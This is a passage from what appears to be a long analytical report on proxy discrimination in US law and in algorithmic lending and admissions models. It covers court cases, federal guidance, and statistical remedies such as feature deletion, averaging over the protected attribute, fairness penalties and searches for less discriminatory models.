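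Justice Alito, dissenting from that refusal, would have compared the old policy with the new one. A brief by Students for Fair Admissions (2026), the group that had sued Harvard, gives a historical example. In the 1920s Harvard began to emphasise character over test scores because its leaders thought too many Jewish students were getting in. The Jewish share of the freshman class fell from 28% in 1925 to under 15%. Jews were less than 4% of the national population, so comparing their share of the class with their share of the population would show no harm from a policy designed to exclude them.

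Comparing outcomes before and after a policy change can mislead in the other direction. When the invented lender switches from postcode to savings, its approval rate for As falls by eight points, but only because it has stopped using a worse measure of risk. The old policy is not a neutral baseline just because it came first. The brief also requires proof of intent, so the drop alone is not enough.

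The Court will now take up the question in a case from Montgomery County, Maryland, about magnet middle schools that choose pupils by lottery. Pupils at more affluent schools, where Asian American children are concentrated, need a higher test score to enter the lottery. Balingit reports that the county calls this "a colorblind lottery", while the parents argue that a district could set a racial target, hit it and avoid any inquiry into its motives.

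### The July 2025 guidance on "unlawful proxies"

On July 29, 2025, without waiting for the Court, the Attorney General issued Justice Department guidance to recipients of federal money. It says they use an unlawful proxy if they intentionally pick a neutral criterion because it correlates with race or sex, or apply one in order to favour or disfavour a group. Its examples include asking job applicants to show "cultural competence", recruiting in areas chosen mainly for their racial make-up, and asking people to describe obstacles they have overcome in a way that rewards experiences tied to race. In September, White House budget director Vought (2025), in *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination*, instructed federal agencies to follow the guidance when they manage grants, so a university that ignores it risks its funding.

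The last example is in tension with the Court's essay exception. The Court allowed universities to value an applicant's account of facing discrimination, but an official could read the guidance as a warning against doing so. Because the guidance refers to intent, a university could defend itself by showing that it valued the applicant's courage and not their race. The guidance likewise permits criteria such as family income, first-generation status and geography unless the university selects them to favour a racial group, so whether a scholarship for first-generation students is lawful depends on why it was created.

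The government has begun to apply this view. According to the Students for Fair Admissions brief, the Justice Department concluded in 2026 that Yale's medical school was discriminating intentionally, citing a presentation about a programme at the University of California, Davis. That programme adjusted grades and test scores for socioeconomic disadvantage, which raised the minority share from 10.7% to 22.7%, and staff charted how closely each factor tracked race. If that account is right, it is strong evidence that staff chose the factors at least partly because they tracked race.

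The brief is weaker on Landscape, a tool the College Board offered to admissions offices until 2025. Landscape averaged six facts about an applicant's school and neighbourhood, including income, crime and housing stability. The brief infers a racial purpose partly because some of these facts correlate with race, but so does almost any accurate measure of disadvantage in the United States. The brief also notes that the country has about two and a half times as many poor white people as poor Black people, which is a reason to doubt that poverty alone is a good proxy for race.

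A criterion chosen for its link with race also changes who is selected within each racial group. California has long banned racial preferences at its public universities, and UCLA redesigned its admissions in 2006 after protests over low Black enrolment. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, predicted that a college under such a ban that wanted to admit more minority students would shift its choices within every group towards applicants who resemble that minority. The minority share of admissions rose by about three percentage points. But Zitzewitz found that most of the change happened within racial groups, and that in every group, applicants with high test scores, low incomes and less educated parents became less likely to be admitted.

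### Can one definition serve both disputes?

Critics of neutral preferences usually define proxies by purpose. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Proxy discrimination necessitates heightened scrutiny* defines a proxy as a characteristic associated with race that someone uses to reach a racial result. This definition also covers a bank that picks ZIP codes to keep Black borrowers out. But its results are lopsided, because it covers a university that deliberately admits more Black applicants and not a model that excludes them by accident.

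Fagan tries to avoid this by setting motive aside for decisions that serve a lawful goal. He compares a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that 100 civilians will die, with one who sets out to kill 100 civilians. The first pilot may be less blameworthy, but a lawmaker who wants fewer deaths should ask whether a more precise missile could destroy the factory and kill only 50. He argues that a court should likewise compare the available models and prefer the one that reaches the goal with the least "proxy power", meaning the least reliance on features that stand in for a protected group. The rule would apply to lenders, employers and universities.

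In one of Fagan's examples, a bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their surname and how many joint accounts they hold, but both features lose all their predictive value once a statistician adds marital status. Under his approach, the bank should use military service instead if it predicts default equally well and is unrelated to marriage. If the alternative is slightly less accurate, he suggests that courts could set a cap and ignore differences in accuracy below it.

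A cap needs a sound measure, and one that Fagan proposes ranks models in the wrong order. He would calculate how much of the variation in the outcome a model explains, then add race and treat a smaller rise in that figure as a sign of less proxy power. But the rise is small when the model already contains a good substitute for race. For the invented lender, postcode explains 1.0% of the variation in default, and adding group raises this to 2.8%, a rise of 1.8 points. A model with no features would show a rise of 2.8 points, so it would score worse than the postcode model, while a feature that matched group perfectly would show no rise and score best. Checking whether the features lose their weight, as in the divorce example, avoids this mistake.

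That check can help with both disputes, but only if the decision-maker's goal is measurable. Suppose a university gives a bonus to everyone from postcode 1. If the goal is to find people who did well despite poor schools, and the schools there are poor, the bonus still picks out the right people when the university compares As only with other As. If the goal is a class with more Bs, the bonus does nothing useful among the As, and the postcode is a pure proxy, as it is for the lender. Fagan notes that Harvard's stated goals included training future leaders and promoting a marketplace of ideas, which nobody could test this way. A lender's goal of repayment is easier to measure.

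People who accept the same definition can still disagree about what is wrong with using a proxy. On Hellman's account, favouring first-generation students sends a different message from favouring a race. The Manhattan Institute's *After Affirmative Action* (2023) objects that colleges adjust such preferences until they reproduce the previous racial balance, which makes the preferences race-blind in operation but not in design. Both can be right about the facts, and the Montgomery County case will not settle the argument because it concerns only whether such claims need proof of disproportionate harm.

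## Can proxy effects be removed, and at what cost?

A lender that finds a proxy in its model can reduce the proxy's effect in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they use the protected attribute. Using the attribute helps because separating a feature's own contribution from its link with a group requires knowing who belongs to the group. But the more a method relies on the attribute, the more likely a court is to call it disparate treatment.

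### Dropping features

The simplest remedy is to delete the suspect feature and retrain the model. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and outside specialists about fair lending work. Most of those who described a remedy named drop-one analysis, in which a reviewer removes one feature at a time, retrains the model and checks how accuracy and the gap between groups change. A former regulator said firms seldom go further.

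Dropping a single feature works fairly well for a model with few features. When the invented lender used only postcode and phone, deleting the postcode removed most of the gap in average scores. The method fails when many features each carry a little information, because a model with 200 weak clues can still guess a person's group after a reviewer deletes any one of them. One participant called drop-one "an old school method" that no longer works.

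A lender also cannot delete everything that correlates with the group. Yang and Dobbie argue in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* that such a rule is unlikely to work in practice because nearly all inputs correlate with race. Deleting a feature also removes whatever it legitimately contributed. In the version of the example with the closed factory, deleting the postcode removes the two points due to the factory as well as the six due to the group.

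The legal risk is low because the model's builders never handle data on race. At many firms, a separate team holds that data and runs the tests. Some builders can't see the results, so they learn that they must change the model but not what to change.

### Adjusting features

Some proxies may only need weakening, as when Upstart capped the variables that measure time. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, by Upstart's Nirek Sharma, generalises this idea with a second model called a feature adjuster.

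The adjuster uses a person's other features, the ones that passed the proxy test, to calculate a correction to add to the suspect feature. It is trained to lower the group's share in the region where the feature is most revealing, with a penalty that keeps the corrections small. Training requires data on group membership, but scoring a new applicant does not.

In simulations with strongly predictive proxies, every adjusted feature passed the test and kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma then used Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Education only just failed the proxy test, because people in the category "some other race" were 12% of the population but 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC, the measure of ranking that Alcarva used, from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjusted version of education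 cut the group's share in the feature's most revealing region to 16% and kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that deletion lost. Adding enough random noise to cut the share to 26% kept only about a tenth of that accuracy.

Testing features one at a time can't show whether the lending model undoes the adjustment. The adjuster calculates its correction from features that the lending model also uses, so a flexible enough model can work out the correction and subtract it. Suppose the adjuster adds 2 to some feature for everyone with a prepaid phone. A model that uses phone type as a feature can take the 2 off again, and even a linear model does this automatically by changing the weight it gives to prepaid phones. The adjusted feature may no longer reveal the group by itself, but combined with the other features it can reveal as much as before. Some of the accuracy that the adjuster preserves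 may therefore come from the proxy effect. Sharma limits the method to simple proxies, leaves combinations to disparate impact testing, and accepts that the law has not settled whether lenders may use group data in this way.

### Averaging over the attribute

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to remove a feature's proxy effect while keeping the feature. The modeller trains a model that includes the protected attribute, so that the weight on each other feature reflects only what that feature adds to the prediction. When scoring people, the model uses the population average of the protected attribute for everyone.

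Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, give the same idea in a form that works with any model. If m(x, z) is the best estimate for someone with profile x in group z, then

blind score = Σ m(x, z) · P(z | x)

averaged score = Σ m(x, z) · P(z)

Both scores are sums over the groups. The blind score weights each group by its share among people with the same profile, so the profile acts as a proxy for group membership. The averaged score weights each group by its share of the whole population, which is the same for every profile.

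In the postcode example, the blind model gives the groups' default rates of 5% and 15% weights of 20% and 80% in postcode 1, which produces a score of 13%. Averaging weights the two rates equally and gives everyone 10%, which removes the postcode effect. But the gap between each group's average score and its true default rate grows from 3.2 points to 5. If the lender still refuses only applicants who score above 10%, it now approves all 1,000 people and has 100 defaults, compared with 35 defaults on 500 loans before.

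That is an extreme case, because the postcode had no effect of its own. The version with the factory shows what averaging can save.

| Method | Score in postcode 0 | Score in postcode 1 | Gap between average score and true rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 7% | 15% | 3.2 points |
| Postcode deleted | 11% | 11% | 5.6 points |
| Averaged over group | 10% | 12% | 5.0 points |

Averaging keeps exactly the factory's two points. Measured by squared error, it keeps 44% of the accuracy that the blind model gets from the postcode, while deleting the postcode keeps none. Pope and Sydnor also found averaging more accurate than dropping contentious variables, using data from a US programme that selects unemployed people for help with finding work.

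Averaged scores can also add up to the wrong total. If Bs in postcode 1 default at 15% and everyone else at 5%, averaging gives 5% in postcode 0 and 10% in postcode 1, so the lender expects 75 defaults and gets 90. Lindholm and colleagues note that weighting the groups differently can correct the total.

Averaging removes proxy effects but can leave disparities between groups. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that the averaged price equals the blind one if group adds no predictive information once the other features are known. Averaging would therefore not change the savings lender's scores, and the lender would still refuse 52% of Bs and 28% of As. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives an example of a price that is free of proxy discrimination but fails all three of the most popular group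 fairness criteria.

Averaging requires customers' ethnicity, which insurers and lenders often don't know. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that needs it for only some customers. The network calculates a price for each ethnic group and predicts customers' ethnicity where it is missing. On simulated data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every customer's ethnicity was recorded, and much more accurate when it was missing for many.

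### Training for equal outcomes

Other methods try to equalise the results themselves. The modeller adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

prediction error + λ · (gap between the groups)

A larger λ increases both equality and error. Adversarial debiasing, which narrowed the gap in Alcarva's data, works similarly, but its penalty depends on how well a second model can predict people's group. The finished model doesn't receive the protected attribute, so it is still formally blind to it.

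Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated an employer that chose among 2,000 job candidates purely on work experience. On average, the men had 11 years of experience and the women 5, and the women had longer hair. A model trained to equalise men's and women's hiring rates did so by favouring long hair. It rejected some short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired long-haired men with much less.

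They then used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Since men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, the researchers added discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. The constrained model rejected 43 applicants whom an ordinary model would have admitted. Five of the 43 were women, all of whom resembled the male applicants in their other features.

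For example, the savings lender could approve equal numbers of As and Bs without using the group column, but only by giving people in postcode 1 a bonus. If it approved two-thirds of the people there who have no savings, it would lend to 400 As and 400 Bs. Forty As would benefit from the bonus, but the 20 Bs without savings in postcode 0, whose risk is the same, would not. The lender would make 200 extra loans, of which about 38 would default. If it used the group column, it could reach equality with 120 extra loans, all to Bs, of which about 23 would default.

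Lipton and colleagues prove that, once you fix how many people to select from each group, the most accurate choice is to take those likeliest to succeed in each, which means a separate cut-off for each group. A blind model that selects the same numbers can at best match this accuracy. On the master's applications, the ordinary model admitted women at 71% of the men's rate. The constrained model could raise this to at most 77.6%, whereas separate cut-offs could raise it to about 100% while lowering accuracy by less than one percentage point. Across five public datasets, the constrained method narrowed the gap on three and widened it slightly on two. On credit card defaults, its accuracy also fell from 82% to 74%, which Lipton and colleagues attribute to the approximations it uses.

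Separate cut-offs also have the advantage of leaving the predicted probabilities intact, whereas a penalty changes them, so a score of 13% may no longer estimate a borrower's chance of default. But separate cut-offs by race are open disparate treatment, and few American lenders would risk them.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) objects that these penalties can also reinforce stereotypes. For example, an admissions model might equalise rates by favouring human-computer interaction, which more women have chosen in the past, over machine learning. Women who wanted to study machine learning would then be worse off.

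### Searching among equally accurate models

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random seed or which records go into the sample. Changing these choices produces models that are about equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. Some of these models lead to fewer refusals for members of a disadvantaged group. A lender can train many models, measure each model's gap in refusal rates between groups, and keep the one with the smallest gap. The lender uses the protected attribute only to compare the finished models.

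In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Logan Koepke and others argue that because less discriminatory alternatives often exist, the law should require firms to make a reasonable search for them, and plaintiffs should not have to find them.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out how far this can go. They measure a lender's utility as the share of good payers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves. An alternative with no gap in approval rates and at least the same utility exists, in principle, whenever the lender's utility is at or below

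U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λ·n₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂)

Group 1 is the group with the higher repayment rate. The groups' repayment rates are r₁ and r₂, their sizes are n₁ and n₂, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of repayers and defaulters. With λ = 1, the threshold for the invented lender is 1 − (500/900) × 0.10, or about 0.94. The postcode model approves 52% of repayers and 35% of defaulters, so its utility is 0.17, well below the threshold. A firm that claims accuracy makes a gap mathematically unavoidable will usually be wrong.

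But the formula assumes that someone can choose people by their actual outcomes. If a lender knows only postcodes, it must approve the same share of applicants in each postcode to equalise approvals, and its utility is then zero. The result rules out one excuse but, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that a usable alternative exists.

They also prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get as close to the best model as it likes, so the result gives firms less of an excuse for not searching than it seems to. A court could therefore ignore alternatives that are only slightly less discriminatory and still count those that are much less so.

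One study trained 10,000 variants of each type of model, picked the one with the smallest gap out of up to 100, and tested it on fresh data. On census records, the search narrowed a random forest's gap by about one percentage point and raised its utility by 0.012. For logistic regression, it narrowed the gap by 1.7 points but lowered utility by 0.019. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, it produced no significant improvement. These gains are modest, and more ambitious searches might do better.

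For the random forest, the search also picked the variant with the smallest gap on fresh data only 37% of the time. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm just because it considered and rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory.

Alternatives are even harder to judge in court. A plaintiff can always construct a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the old records and everyone who applied later. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and produces no gap in approval rates between groups of later applicants, but it is useless because it approves every new applicant. Developers normally catch such rules by testing them on data not used to build the model, but in court no such data remain. The researchers conclude that judges must ask whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. A plaintiff with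 newer data can also see which of two equally good models happened to treat the groups more equally, which the firm could not have known when it chose between them.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) tests statistically whether a better alternative exists, and assumes that none does unless the data show otherwise. This is ordinary statistical practice, but with few records the test will seldom reject that assumption, so uncertainty favours the firm. The test also requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group separately, a condition that is hard to meet.

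Firms vary widely in how much performance they will give up. *The Fair Lending Model* reports that a few train thousands of candidate models and accept a loss of 1% to 2% in performance. Others accept no loss, and one specialist had heard modellers treat a change of one millionth in AUC as meaningful. Another specialist complained that the same firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Fair lending staff only advise, and executives decide whether the loss is worth it.

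### Changing the target or the data

A search like this keeps the target and the training data fixed, so it could not have found the savings score, which lowered both defaults and the Bs' refusal rate. It also could not have fixed the hospital software, whose makers had to change what it predicted. When the problem is a missing feature or a bad target, adding the feature or changing the target can improve accuracy and reduce the proxy effect at the same time.

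The right remedy depends on what causes the problem. In one version of the example, both groups really default at 5%, but stricter collectors make the Bs' recorded rate 15%. If the lender recorded a default after the same number of missed payments for everyone, the model would correctly score everyone at 5%. Averaging over group would instead score everyone at 10%, twice the true rate.

Cofone would go further and train models on data deliberately altered to reflect how the population might have looked without structural inequality. If the invented lender edited its records so that both groups defaulted at 10%, a blind model would again score everyone at 10%. That is an improvement if the recorded difference comes from biased collectors. But if Bs really default more often, the model underestimates their risk, and some of them may take on loans they can't repay.

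New data cost money and may not exist. They can also reveal group membership, so a lender that adds them has to check for proxies again.

### How small the cost is

People who favour these remedies often say they reduce accuracy very little, and several results support this. Removing education lowered AUC by 0.009 in the census test, and the search slightly improved a random forest. However, Upstart's monitor estimated that the fairest alternative it examined would cut expected profits by 12.2%.

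An average can also make the effect of a proxy look smaller than it is. Postcode improves the invented lender's squared error by only 1%, but without it the default rate on approved loans rises from 7% to 10%. Postcode also determined whether 500 people got loans. A small change in average error therefore doesn't show that removing a proxy would do little damage, or that keeping it is harmless.

The drawbacks of removing a proxy effect depend mostly on why the groups' outcomes differ. If the difference comes from something the lender could measure, such as savings, better data can remove the proxy effect and improve the scores. If no permitted feature captures the difference, someone will be worse off. Goel (2025) co-wrote an audit of about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model excluded race and sex. Loans to men and to Black borrowers made less profit than others,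 because the model underestimated Black borrowers' risk and overestimated women's. Including race and sex in the model would correct these errors. Averaging over race and sex would probably make the errors worse, as it did for the invented lender, and women would pay more than their risk justifies.

### Whether training with the attribute is lawful

Cofone describes a paradox in American law, where a firm must ignore the protected attribute to avoid disparate treatment but consider it to avoid disparate impact. Many lenders resolve this by keeping the attribute out of model building. An industry lawyer cited in *The Fair Lending Model* said that firms like theirs don't think they may use demographics to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black, Bogen and their colleagues disagree, following Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), which notes that discarding demographic information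 makes bias harder to detect and could sometimes make it worse.

The Constitution gives reason for caution, as do lending statutes. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Ho and Xiang (2020) warned that courts would probably treat many fairness methods as "algorithmic affirmative action", because the cases on university admissions had turned against any formal numerical weight for race, whatever its purpose. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on Harvard has made that warning more pressing. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie challenge the view that using a protected characteristic always violates equal protection. They offer two statistical corrections that use race to remove its direct and proxy effects, and argue that these uphold the principles behind equal protection.

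The methods probably carry different legal risks. Averaging gives an applicant the same score whatever their group, so it passes the Office of Legal Counsel's test of whether the decision would change if the attribute did. It is meant to measure what a postcode contributes by itself. A penalty on unequal approvals is meant to change the balance between groups, which the Office treats as intentional discrimination when the attribute is race. Under *Ricci*, employers have some room to design a fair test before anyone takes it, but it is unclear how far that extends to a training penalty.

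A model that doesn't take group membership as an input also offers less protection than it seems to. Lipton and colleagues show that if the other features reveal the group completely, a model trained with a penalty for group disparities can do anything that a model with group as an input could. This approach also gives developers a reason to add features that predict only group membership. A court that approved the first model and condemned the second would be basing its decision on whether group was an explicit input, not on what the models can do.

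As a compromise, some firms' legal departments let staff use demographic data to choose between finished models, but not to train them. One firm lets its modellers run an automatic bias estimator but limits the number of runs, because a modeller who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information from the results. These practices developed when regulators expected lenders to look for better models. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and since July 2026 the CFPB's rule has removed much of that risk.
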